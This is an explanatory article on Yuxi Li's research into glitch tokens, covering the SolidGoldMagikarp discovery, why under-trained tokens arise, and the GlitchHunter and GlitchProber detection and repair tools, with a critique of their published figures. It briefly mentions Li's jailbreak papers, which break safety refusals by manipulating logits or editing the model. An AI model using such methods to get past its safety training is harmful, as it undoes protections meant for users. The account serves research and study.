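# Yuxi Li on glitch tokens and logit-based jailbreaking of language models

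## Who is Yuxi Li, and what are glitch tokens?

Yuxi Li is a researcher at Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST) in Wuhan, China, who studies how large language models fail. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they write by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Some of Li's work is on glitch tokens, which are items in a model's vocabulary that the model fails to handle in tasks as simple as repeating a word. Li also studies jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to give an answer that its safety training should prevent.

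In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues sorted glitch tokens into types and built a tool called GlitchHunter to find them. They posted the preprint on 15 April, and the paper appeared in July in the proceedings of FSE, a software engineering conference. Li and Yi Liu of Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore are its equal first authors. Later that year, *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presented a tool that looks for glitch tokens inside the model and tries to repair them. Li is an equal first author of that paper with Zhibo Zhang and Wuxia Bai. Meng, a co-author, reports on the web page *Selected Research Projects* that the group's research won a distinguished paper award at the conference where GlitchProber appeared, but doesn't name the winning paper.

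Yuxi Li is first author of "Lockpicking LLMs", a 2024 preprint on jailbreaking that uses a model's raw scores to break its refusals, according to co-author Yuekang Li's entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) returned to jailbreaking that December in *Model-Editing-Based Jailbreak against Safety-aligned Large Language Models*.

Both glitch token papers, the December paper and Li's conference profile, *Yuxi Li*, list HUST as Li's affiliation. The NTU addresses belong to co-authors, including Yi Liu, Gelei Deng and Ling Shi. Yuxi Li is a common name, but the HUST address or the researcher identifier ORCID 0009-0008-8032-3841 distinguishes this Li's papers from a namesake's.

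### From text to tokens and back

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of computer code. Many tokens include the space before them, which is why writers quote the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a space at the start. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, use a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

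Li and colleagues illustrate the process with the unfinished sentence "Jack is a boy, Jane is a". The tokenizer splits it into tokens, and the model looks up an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that represents the token. In the models they tested GlitchHunter on, each list had up to 5,120 numbers. The model's computation starts from these numbers rather than the token's letters, so if an embedding is bad, the model can't use the spelling instead.

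The embeddings then pass through the model's layers, which combine them into a final list of numbers, h, standing for the text so far. The model also holds an output vector u for every token in the vocabulary, and it multiplies the two to get that token's logit, its raw score as a candidate for the next position:

z_i = u_i · h

To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each one and divides by the total:

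p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose that " girl" has a logit of 9, " woman" 7 and " doctor" 4, and that all other tokens score too low to matter. Their probabilities are then about 88%, 12% and under 1%. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Researchers who want repeatable results mostly use that setting.

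Training sets all these numbers, which start out more or less random. The developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and after each prediction they adjust its parameters so that the token that actually came next would score slightly higher. Safety training comes afterwards. People rank sample answers by how safe they are, and a second model learns to score answers the way those people did. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is still a string of tokens picked by their logits, and "Lockpicking LLMs" exploits this.

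### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins discovered glitch tokens by accident in January 2023, while working at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They were grouping tokens into clusters by their embeddings and looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023, *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*). Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so they expected each of these tokens to be typical of its cluster. Instead, they kept finding the same few strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", which had no visible connection to the clusters.

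Many of these tokens had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that their embeddings were unusually small. The pattern depended on the model. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found it in the smallest GPT-2 and in GPT-J, an open-weight model with GPT-2's vocabulary, but in the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens tended to lie as far from the average as possible. The odd tokens also seemed to group into a few clusters, a tendency that GlitchHunter later exploited.

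Rumbelow and Watkins found no explanation through web searches, so they asked ChatGPT. When they told it to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it returned "distribute", and for " TheNitromeFan" it returned "182". They also tried twelve wordings of the request on davinci-instruct-beta, an older OpenAI model that gave them more control over the settings. Some replies were evasions ("I can't hear you"), some were unrelated words, and a few were insults. The replies could also change from one run to the next, even at temperature 0. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the leading candidates for the next token had almost equal logits in these cases, so rounding errors decided between them.

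They then ran the repetition test on the entire vocabulary. The older model failed on a few thousand tokens, and a further check with ChatGPT cut the list to 374. They judged 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite", one of the confused tokens, as "website". This is unsurprising, since "bsite" rarely occurs outside "website", but a strict repetition test still counts it as a failure. The number of glitch tokens a model has therefore depends a good deal on the test.

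OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT's behaviour by 14 February 2023, but the search for the strings' origins continued. In a third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the pair and their readers traced several to a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per comment, and a leaderboard lists the most active members. Others came from the product pages of online shops, the log files of games such as Minecraft and Kerbal Space Program, and a Japanese mobile game called Puzzle & Dragons. The token " davidjl" is probably the start of the username davidjl123. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reported that this user had made 163,477 counting posts, and noted that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, rendered the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

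### Why a vocabulary contains tokens that a model cannot use

Rumbelow and Watkins offered what they called a "possible, partial explanation", which has become the usual one. Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text. A username that appears often on a counting forum can be frequent enough in the tokenizer's text to become a single token. If the developers then leave that forum out of the training text, the model has almost no chance to learn the token, which is called an under-trained token.

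In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024), of the AI company Cohere, explain how this affects a model's parameters. They start with models that keep separate vectors for reading a token and for producing it. Training adjusts a token's reading vector, or embedding, only when the token occurs in the text. If it never occurs, the embedding stays near its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, which steadily reduces unused parameters. Each training step also lowers the output scores, or logits, of the tokens that did not come next. If a token never comes next, training only ever lowers its score, so the model learns to give it a very low logit in any context. This explains both behaviours Rumbelow and Watkins saw. The model receives something close to noise when it reads the token, and it can hardly ever produce the token, even when asked just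 to repeat it.

If the same account is right, under-trained tokens should be detectable from the embeddings alone. Land and Bartolo tested this on OLMo v1.7, a model whose developers published its training data, so anyone can count how often each token occurs. Their measures closely followed these counts across ten orders of magnitude. For other models, without such counts, they took the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary and prompted the model to repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability never reached 1%.

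Two pairs of models from their results come close to a controlled experiment. GPT-NeoX's tokenizer was built from the same collection of text as its training data, and only 10 of 993 suspect tokens were confirmed. OLMo uses that tokenizer with different training data, and 178 of 993 were confirmed. GPT-2 and GPT-J also share a tokenizer. The largest GPT-2 had 67 confirmed tokens out of 999, while GPT-J, whose training data was less similar to the text used to build the tokenizer, had 200. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is on GPT-J's list but not GPT-2's. The models differ in other ways too, but the mismatch between tokenizer and training text seems to explain most of the difference in these counts.

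A token can also become rare without filtering. Nearly all current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the merged pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this many thousands of times and keeps all the earlier pieces, including some that are useful only as steps towards longer tokens. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, gives counts for such pieces in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The token " practitioner" occurs there 9,942 times, but the fragment " practition" occurs only 13 times, mostly in misspellings, because the tokenizer uses the longer entry wherever it can. Rarity alone does not determine whether a token misbehaves. In GPT-2, "ortunately", with 14 occurrences, misbehaved, while " volunte", with 34, did not.

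An under-trained token is one that appeared rarely in a model's training data, while a glitch token is one that the model mishandles when someone uses it. Most of the famous examples are both, but a model can also mishandle a token that appeared fairly often in training, particularly if the test is strict. Li's papers define glitch tokens by such tests.

Newer models still have glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of a model's vocabulary as under-trained. In January 2025 Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, drew attention to a search for such tokens in two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The models treated the token " Nameeee" sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression. Security researchers are still working on detection and repair, as in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* by Tang, Qi and colleagues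 (2026), a paper for the USENIX Security conference.

### One missing space

Li and colleagues begin with an example from Text-Davinci-003, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. They asked it, "What do we know about The Nitrome?" Nitrome is a game studio in London, and the model sensibly described it as an independent developer founded in 2004 with more than 100 games. When they deleted the space and asked about "TheNitrome", the model instead described curry as a dish from the Indian subcontinent, made with spices and herbs and served with rice or bread.

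The two questions differ only by a missing space, which a human reader would take for a typo, but the model receives different tokens for each. With the space, the tokenizer splits the name into " Nit" and "rome", two ordinary tokens with usable embeddings, and the model had evidently learned what the pair refers to. Without the space, the text matches a single vocabulary entry, " TheNitrome", so the tokenizer uses that instead.

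The vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" because it is an intermediate merge towards " TheNitromeFan", the username of one of the Reddit counters, not because the studio is famous. Tokens are numbered in the order they were merged, with "Nitrome" at 42066, " TheNitrome" at 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" at 42090. The tokenizer uses the longest entry for the full username, so " TheNitrome" could appear in training only where someone had written it without "Fan" at the end. According to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, "Nitrome" occurs as a token 8 times in OpenWebText, while " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan" never occur.

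So the model received an otherwise normal question containing an embedding that training had barely updated, and processed it like any other. There may be no particular reason why it arrived at curry.

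## What did the 2024 study find, and how does GlitchHunter work?

Researchers found the first glitch tokens mostly in one OpenAI vocabulary, with much manual investigation. Li and colleagues wanted to run the same test on several models, and then find a faster way to run it. They chose seven models: Text-Davinci-003, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 from OpenAI, Llama2-7b-chat and Llama2-13b-chat from Meta, and two other open-weight models, Mistral-7b-Instruct and Vicuna-13b. The "7b" in a model's name means 7 billion parameters.

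Li and colleagues count three tokenizers among the seven models. The tokenizers' vocabularies of 32,000, 50,257 and 100,260 entries add up to the 182,517 tokens in the study. Mistral probably has a fourth tokenizer, because the same tokenizer should give the same total for the same dataset, and one of the study's datasets comes to 4,861,603 tokens for both Llama 2 models and Vicuna but 4,679,054 for Mistral.

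### Three tasks and a score

Li and colleagues asked each model to repeat every token, spell it with hyphens, and say how many characters it has. For "Hello" the right answers are "Hello", "H-e-l-l-o" and 5. Each prompt started with three worked examples, and the repetition and spelling prompts ended with the opening of a cooperative answer ("Of course!"), which makes a refusal less likely. They set the temperature to 0 and ran each experiment five times.

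A token's glitch score is minus the number of tasks the model gets right:

C(t) = −(repetition + spelling + length)

Each term is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so scores range from −3, when the model passes all three tests, to 0, when it fails them all. Li and colleagues call a token a glitch token if its score is −2 or higher. For example, if a model repeats and spells a token correctly but miscounts its letters, the score is −(1 + 1 + 0) = −2, so the token is a glitch token, just like one that the model can't repeat. A threshold of −1 would require at least two failures.

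One worked example in the repetition prompt is wrong as printed, because its answer omits the dollar sign from a string of symbols. This may only be a typesetting error. But if the actual prompt contained it, the models were given a bad example for strings of symbols, which turned out to be among the hardest to repeat.

### Defective tokens or poor counting?

The one-failure rule makes sense if a wrong letter count indicates a defective token. A model that hardly saw a token in training will probably fail at every task involving it, including counting its letters. But models don't receive the letters of ordinary tokens either, so they may miscount the letters in a word they otherwise handle well.

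Language models often miscount characters in ordinary strings. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) asked models how many times a given character occurs in ordinary strings of 4 to 10 characters. GPT-3.5-turbo was right 79.11% of the time and Mistral-7B 71.65%. Errors were more common when the word was longer or the correct count was higher, but how the tokenizer split the word made little difference. Worked examples in the prompt can also matter a great deal. In *Tokenization Falling Short*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024) found that Llama3-8B got 0% of such questions right without examples and 81% with three, although GPT-4 turbo was nearly perfect either way.

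A model can give the wrong letter count even when nothing is wrong with the token and the model has the right count internally. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on letter-counting questions with answers of 1, 2 or 3. The models did about as well as random guessing. Yet simple classifiers trained on the models' internal layers could detect the correct counts, and the researchers traced much of the failure to the last layers, which lowered the score of the correct answer.

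The spelling task has a similar problem. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, had models spell single tokens of at least five lowercase letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of them correctly, but Amber-6.7B, with a 32,000-token vocabulary, spelled only 58.86% correctly. A spelling test would flag about four in ten of these tokens for Amber.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *GlitchPatch*. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran the three tasks on the whole vocabularies of ten mostly newer models. Between 80% and 88% of each vocabulary passed all three, so these models can count the characters of most tokens. Tang and colleagues conclude that length failures are largely specific to particular tokens. Their results are a fair reply to the claim that the models can't count at all, but they don't show that the failing tokens are defective, since some strings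 are longer or stranger than others.

In the same test, between 15% and 29% of the flagged tokens failed only the length task. Li and colleagues give no counts per task, so readers can't subtract such tokens from their total. Some of their examples look like ordinary mistakes. GPT-3.5-turbo spelled "hierarchy" as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y", perhaps mixing in the word "hyphens" from the prompt, and Llama2-7b-chat counted seven characters in "Bitmap".

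The totals also depend heavily on the details of the test. For Mistral-7B, Tang and colleagues found 6,240 tokens that failed at least one task, while the 2024 results imply about 1,016. The two groups used different prompts and may have used different versions of the model. Even so, a sixfold gap under nominally the same rule suggests that neither number is a fixed property of the model. Failing to repeat a token seems to be much better evidence of a defect than miscounting its characters.

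### Symptoms and types

Li and colleagues report 7,895 glitch tokens in all. In their introduction they attribute this number to the repetition task alone, but in their description of the method they say it counts tokens that failed any of the three tasks.

Three of the researchers sorted the wrong answers independently and then agreed on five symptoms:

- **Spelling mistake:** Llama2-13b-chat repeated the German word "wurden" as "werden".
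- **Incapability:** GPT-4 answered that a string of punctuation was empty.
- **Hallucinatory completion:** Llama2-7b-chat spelled "atform" as "F-A-R-M-T-B".
- **Question repetition:** GPT-3.5-turbo answered "BundleOrNil" with the prompt's own phrase, "Of course! Here is the repeated string:".
- **Random characters:** Mistral-7b-Instruct repeated "}}^" as "^^^^".

In the repetition task, random characters were the most common symptom for all seven models, ranging from 29.74% of wrong answers for Llama2-7b-chat to 80.22% for GPT-3.5-turbo. In the spelling task, spelling mistakes were the most common symptom for five models. In the length task, every wrong answer counts as a hallucinatory completion by definition, so the 100% rate for each model is uninformative.

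Only GPT-4 showed incapability, in 0.98% of its repetition failures and 2.65% of its spelling failures. One of the examples is a refusal to repeat a slur, which arguably doesn't belong there because the study's definition of a glitch token excludes cases where a model objects on safety grounds.

Glitch tokens also led to much longer answers, averaging 198.56 tokens, compared with 59.34 for normal tokens. In one case, at temperature 0, Text-Davinci-003 responded to a string of question marks and hyphens with an obscene insult. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that glitch tokens can bring out toxic content. They report only one such reply and no rate, so their evidence shows that this can happen but not how often.

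They also sorted the tokens into five types by what the strings look like. The table shows each type's share for three of the models.

| Type | Example | Text-Davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word: common words run together | ByPrimaryKey | 8.02% | 2.88% | 20.00% |
| Letter: letters that form no word | davidjl | 26.07% | 6.31% | 27.42% |
| Character: no letters at all | }}^ | 36.39% | 47.59% | 5.04% |
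| Letter-character: a mixture | \GeneratedValue | 16.91% | 34.81% | 1.94% |
| Special: contains a non-ASCII character, such as an accented letter | réalis | 12.61% | 8.41% | 45.60% |

The mix of glitch token types differs greatly between tokenizers. Character tokens are the most common type in all three OpenAI models, while special tokens are the most common in the other four. However, Li and colleagues don't report how common each type is in the vocabulary as a whole. If a vocabulary contains many accented words, many of its glitch tokens will have accents even if accented words are no more likely than others to fail.

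### Overlap between models and use in real text

GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 share a tokenizer and have 1,827 glitch tokens (65.04%) in common. The two Llama 2 models also share a tokenizer but have only 1,070 (33.56%) in common. The study's later results imply that the smaller Llama model has about 2,300 glitch tokens and the larger about 2,200. Two random lists of those sizes from a vocabulary of 32,000 would share about 160, so the overlap is still far greater than chance would produce. A glitch token in one model is therefore a good candidate in a related model, but it still has to be tested there.

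Llama2-13b-chat and Vicuna-13b share 955 glitch tokens, or 41.76%, a greater overlap than between the two Llama 2 models. Li and colleagues attribute this overlap to the two models being the same size. But Vicuna is a Llama model with further training, so the models' common origin would explain the overlap at least as well.

To see how often people would run into glitch tokens, the researchers counted them in three datasets that developers use to train chatbots. Averaged over the seven models, glitch tokens made up 3.39% of the tokens in Alpaca-52k, 2.09% in ShareGPT-52k and 2.22% in ShareGPT-90k. Individual models ranged from 0.94% for Text-Davinci-003 on ShareGPT-90k to 6.68% for Vicuna-13b on Alpaca-52k.

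These percentages are surprisingly high for tokens that models are supposed to have rarely seen. The results imply that about 4.9% of Vicuna's vocabulary consists of glitch tokens. They make up 6.68% of the Alpaca text, so as a group they are more common than the average token. A few very frequent tokens might account for most of this, but the three-task test must be flagging some tokens that are common in ordinary text, and few of those are likely to be under-trained. The 2% to 3% is not the share of text that triggers behaviour like the curry answer.

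### How GlitchHunter searches a vocabulary

Testing every token takes hours per model, so GlitchHunter is designed to test fewer. It relies on glitch tokens having similar embeddings. Li and colleagues used a technique called UMAP to plot the embeddings of Llama2-7b-chat in two dimensions, and most of the glitch tokens lay close together. If the tool finds one glitch token, it should find others nearby. It needs the model's embeddings, so it can't search closed models such as GPT-4.

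The tool first builds a graph in which each token is a point, linked to its 50 nearest neighbours. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1:

w(i, j) = exp(−max(0, d(i, j) − ρ_i) / σ_i)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between the embeddings of tokens i and j, and ρ_i is the distance from token i to its nearest neighbour, so the link to the nearest neighbour always has weight 1. σ_i controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The tool sets it separately for each token so that the 50 weights add up to log₂(50), or about 5.64. Suppose a token's nearest neighbour is at distance 0.8, another is at 1.0, and σ_i is 0.1. The second link then has weight exp(−0.2 / 0.1), or about 0.14. Adjusting σ_i for each token gives tokens in crowded and sparse regions comparable links.

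Next, the Leiden algorithm divides the graph into clusters with strong links inside them and weak links between them. The resolution setting, which Li and colleagues set to 75, controls the number of clusters. They preferred Leiden to the better-known K-means because the results of K-means depend on its starting points.

GlitchHunter then picks 5% of the tokens in each cluster at random and tests them on the model. It keeps the whole cluster if the sample contains a glitch token and discards it otherwise. It builds a new graph from the remaining tokens, clusters them again and takes new samples. When a round discards nothing, the tool stops and reports all the remaining tokens as glitch tokens.

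This procedure saves time but can permanently discard glitch tokens. If a cluster of 100 tokens contains 20 glitch tokens, a sample of five misses all 20 about 32% of the time, and the tool then discards them. If 60 of the 100 are glitch tokens, the risk is under 1%. GlitchHunter should therefore detect densely grouped glitch tokens well and scattered ones poorly.

### Results on eight models

Li and colleagues tested GlitchHunter on eight open-weight models: the four from the first part of the study, two sizes of GPT-2, and two versions of ChatGLM, a Chinese model. They compared its output with that of a full scan and three simple methods. One picks half the vocabulary at random, and another does the same but removes common English words. The third divides the embeddings into 50 clusters with K-means and reports the cluster nearest the centre.

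| Method | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random half | 3.21% | 39.27% |
| Random half without common English words | 7.34% | 30.54% |
| K-means cluster nearest the centre | 30.14% | 24.43% |
| GlitchHunter | 99.44% | 63.20% |

Almost every token GlitchHunter reported was a glitch token, but it missed more than a third of the glitch tokens overall. Its recall ranged from 44.68% on ChatGLM-6b to 79.83% on Vicuna-13b.

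Li and colleagues included the method that removes English words because, they write, common English words aren't glitch tokens. But removing those words lowered the average number of glitch tokens found from 703 to 559, and for Llama2-7b-chat from 898 to 604. So about a third of the glitch tokens that the study's own test found in Llama2-7b-chat were on the list of English words. This is another reason to think the test often picks up general weaknesses in spelling and counting.

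### Errors in the published numbers

Several of the printed figures are inconsistent. Li and colleagues give GlitchHunter's average running time as 72 minutes 41 seconds, but the eight times in their table average 82 minutes 41 seconds. A full scan averaged 364 minutes 54 seconds, so the saving is about 77%, not the 80.22% they report. They also say that a full scan typically takes over a week, which is hard to reconcile with an average of about six hours, unless they mean all the models and repetitions together.

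Li and colleagues report a recall of 44.68% for ChatGLM-6b in the preprint but 65.48% in the published table, the same figure as for Llama2-13b-chat. Only 44.68% fits the overall average of 63.20%, so the published figure is probably a copying error.

A random half of the vocabulary should contain about half of the glitch tokens, but the table lists its recall as about 39% for every model. Drawing tokens with replacement, so that the same token can come up more than once, would give this result, with an expected recall of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39.3%. The comparison made GlitchHunter look better than it should, though its 63.20% would still beat 50%.

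In their introduction, Li and colleagues say that GlitchHunter beats the other methods by up to 30.14% in precision and 39.27% in recall. Those figures are actually the other methods' best scores, not GlitchHunter's margins over them. The real margins are 69.3 percentage points in precision, which the introduction understates, and 23.9 in recall, which it overstates.

The printed algorithm also has a problem. It keeps a cluster if the share of glitch tokens in the sample is greater than or equal to a threshold, which the researchers set at 0. No share is below 0, so the tool would keep every cluster, stop after one round and report the entire vocabulary. According to the text, the share must exceed the threshold, and the real program presumably requires this.

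These errors don't change most of the main findings. GlitchHunter still has the best precision and recall of the four methods, and it reduces the time needed by about three-quarters. The finding that glitch tokens cluster also holds, and the K-means results are better evidence for it than the map of a single model. Glitch tokens made up 30.14% of the K-means clusters on average, but only about 4% of the vocabularies after correction for the repeated draws.

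The precision of 99.44% is harder to accept as it stands. GlitchHunter reports whole clusters after testing only a sample of each, so its results should include some normal tokens, yet its precision was exactly 100% on seven of the eight models. Perhaps the actual program tests every remaining token before reporting it. That would make high precision almost automatic, because the researchers used the same kind of test to decide which tokens were glitch tokens. It might also explain why GlitchHunter processed 27% as much text as a full scan, when it is described as sampling 5% of each cluster. But the published algorithm has no such step, and a final check should also have given 100% precision on ChatGLM2-6b, where it was 95.51%.

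Li and colleagues say that figure is lower because ChatGLM2-6b's tokens are denser, since it has half the vocabulary of ChatGLM-6b in a space with the same number of dimensions. But fewer points in the same space would normally be more spread out. Zhang and colleagues later ran GlitchHunter at its default settings as a baseline for GlitchProber.

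## Can glitch tokens be detected and repaired from inside a model?

GlitchHunter searches a model's embeddings, which are the same for every prompt. GlitchProber uses the numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt containing the token being tested. Zhang and colleagues hoped to find glitch tokens faster this way, and to correct the faulty numbers so that the model would handle the tokens properly.

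Each layer of a model has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention mixes information between positions in the text, using weights between 0 and 1 to set how much each position takes from the earlier ones. The MLP then processes each position separately. In the models Zhang and colleagues studied, the MLP computes two lists of numbers, the gate and the data, and multiplies them item by item, so a gate value close to zero blocks the matching data value.

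### Different values in the later layers

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens, and it failed on 6,425. They then recorded the attention weights and MLP values for these tokens and for an equal number of normal ones. The attention weights were mostly low for normal tokens and more spread out for glitch tokens. They plotted the MLP values using principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses data into a few dimensions while keeping as much of the variation as possible. The normal tokens formed a dense cluster, and the glitch tokens were scattered.

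They also measured how much the two groups differed in each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the values of one group would have to shift to match the other. If every value were 0.3 higher in one group, the distance would be 0.3. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31.

Attention weights also differed between normal and glitch tokens in Qwen-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In Qwen, they were mostly below 0.2 for normal tokens and above 0.8 for glitch tokens, while in Mistral they were around 0.5 and 0.7. Fan, Li and Li (2026) later found the same increase towards the output in Mistral in *GlitchCleaner*, with the largest differences in the MLP gate and data.

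The pattern therefore seems real, but its cause is less certain. Zhang and colleagues think small early errors grow as they pass through the layers. However, the Wasserstein distance for MLP values also increases if all the values in later layers are larger, unless the researchers rescaled them. The glitch tokens probably also included more symbols and foreign word fragments than a random sample of normal tokens. Comparing them with normal tokens of the same type would show how much of the difference comes from the type of string.

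### Detection with a classifier

GlitchProber uses these differences to decide which tokens to test:

1. It picks 10% of the vocabulary at random and asks the model to repeat each token, which gives a set of labelled examples.
2. It records the attention weights and MLP values for these tokens in selected layers (19 to 28 in Llama 2) and uses PCA to compress them to 75 numbers per token.
3. It trains a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, on these examples.
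4. It runs the model once on each remaining token and applies the classifier. If the classifier predicts a glitch token, the tool asks the model to repeat it, and keeps it on the list only if the model fails.

This saves time because reading a prompt takes one pass through the model, while answering the repetition question takes about twenty.

Zhang and colleagues report 100% precision on all five models they tested, but GlitchProber's design guarantees this because its final check is the same repetition test they use to define a glitch token. When they removed that check, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from an average of 0.86 to 0.52. This implies that only about 40% of the tokens the classifier flagged were glitch tokens. The classifier is still useful as a rough filter when it leaves far fewer tokens to test.

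| Model | GlitchHunter recall | GlitchProber recall | GlitchHunter time | GlitchProber time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 30.43% | 69.22% | 74 min | 62 min |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 44.37% | 67.41% | 64 min | 43 min |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 14.42% | 63.08% | 721 min | 93 min |
| Gemma-2b-it | 10.56% | 62.18% | 681 min | 97 min |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 32.84% | 60.45% | 825 min | 141 min |
| Average | 26.52% | 64.47% | 473 min | 87 min |

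GlitchProber found more glitch tokens than GlitchHunter on every model and took less time. The average time is calculated from the five individual times because the printed average of 89 minutes doesn't match them. A full scan averaged 1,610 minutes, about eighteen times as long as GlitchProber, but it ran three tasks per token while GlitchProber ran only one. If the tasks take about equally long, a repetition-only scan would take about 537 minutes, roughly six times as long as GlitchProber.

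The abstract gives an average F1 of 0.86, which these results can't produce. With precision P and recall R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

so 100% precision and 64.47% recall give 0.78, the figure in the paper's main results. The 0.86 matches the average in the experiment that removed parts of the tool. That experiment may have used a larger sample, because its score for Llama 2, 0.853, is close to the 0.854 that the researchers report elsewhere for a 30% sample.

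The results for larger samples are odd too. Recall on Llama 2 rose to 78.12% with a 70% sample. But the tool directly tests every token in the sample, which would include about 70% of the glitch tokens, so the classifier must have found only about 27% of the rest, compared with 66% when the sample was 10%. More examples shouldn't make a classifier that much worse. The printed algorithm never adds the sampled glitch tokens to its output, but if the tool worked that way, recall couldn't exceed about 30%. Perhaps the researchers calculated some of these figures only on tokens outside the sample.

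GlitchHunter's 26.52% is also far below the 63.20% that Li and colleagues reported for it. At least part of the gap comes from using a different list of glitch tokens. On Llama 2, GlitchHunter found about 1,494 of roughly 2,300 glitch tokens in the old comparison and 1,955 of 6,425 in the new one.

### Repairing the values

Researchers call each item in the MLP's lists a neuron. GlitchProber uses a sample of normal tokens to select two groups of neurons. Neurons in the active group have values above 1 for more than 99% of the sample, while those in the silent group never exceed 1. When the model processes a glitch token, the tool adds β to the values in the active group and divides the values in the silent group by α.

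The tool calculates β from how far the active neurons fall short on glitch tokens, and α from how much the silent ones exceed their normal values. If β is 1.5 and α is 4, an active neuron with a value of 0.4 rises to 1.9, and a silent one with a value of 2 falls to 0.5. The tool doesn't change attention, because that could disrupt the links between tokens. It also leaves the last few layers alone, because changing them made the repair less effective.

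The method is crude because it applies the same adjustment to every neuron in a group, whatever each neuron's error. Zhang and colleagues call the linear formulas for α and β "untenable" in their discussion of limitations. Even so, the method repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average, ranging from 37.60% for Mistral to 62.58% for Llama 2. Using the α and β values from the example above for all models repaired 36.79%.

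Zhang and colleagues report repair rates only for the repetition task. They don't test whether a model can spell a repaired token, count its letters or use it in an answer. A model that can copy " TheNitrome" may still be unable to answer questions about the game studio Nitrome.

Normal abilities declined somewhat. On Llama 2, accuracy fell from 31.5% to 30.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 45.3% to 41.7% on MMLU, a broad exam. The share of programming problems solved at the first attempt fell by a fifth, from 12.9% to 10.3%. The researchers call the maths and programming results comparable with the original model's. Both are better than the results of retraining the whole model on 3,000 repetition examples, which cut the programming score to 0.9%.

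Fan and colleagues tested their own simple implementation of GlitchProber's repair. Four of the five models kept most of their ability, but Yi-6B-Chat's score on GSM8K fell from 40.71% to 11.22%. Llama 2 slowed from 66 tokens per second to 12. A better implementation might be faster, but the Yi result suggests that the repair can be harmful if its settings don't suit the model.

### Searching by weights or by uncertainty

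Land and Bartolo avoid most of this computation by looking for a cause instead of a symptom. If a model has separate vectors for reading and producing tokens, they look for unusually short embeddings. If it uses the same vectors for both, they compare each one with the average vector of entries known to be unused, such as placeholders never assigned to any text. In Llama 2 7B, only 20 of the 639 flagged tokens failed the repetition test, so this method looks for a much narrower group of tokens than GlitchProber does.

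Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, criticise all three earlier tools for relying on patterns in embeddings or internal values that might not hold in other models. They search for uncertainty instead. After a request to repeat a token t, they calculate the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

H(t) = −Σ_v p(v) log p(v)

The entropy is 0 if the model gives one token all the probability, and about 1.39 if it divides the probability equally among four. Calculating it for every token would take as long as a full scan, so GlitchMiner starts from one token, c, and estimates the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings:

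H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (e_t − e_c)

Here e_t and e_c are the two embeddings, and the gradient ∇H(c) describes how the entropy would change if the embedding of c moved slightly. The estimate is reliable only over short distances, so the search stays among close neighbours. The tool tests the eight most promising tokens, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats.

With 2,000 candidates per model, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 83 for GlitchHunter. Its lead over Land and Bartolo's method was largest on Llama 2, at 532 to 186, but their much simpler method did slightly better on Qwen2.5.

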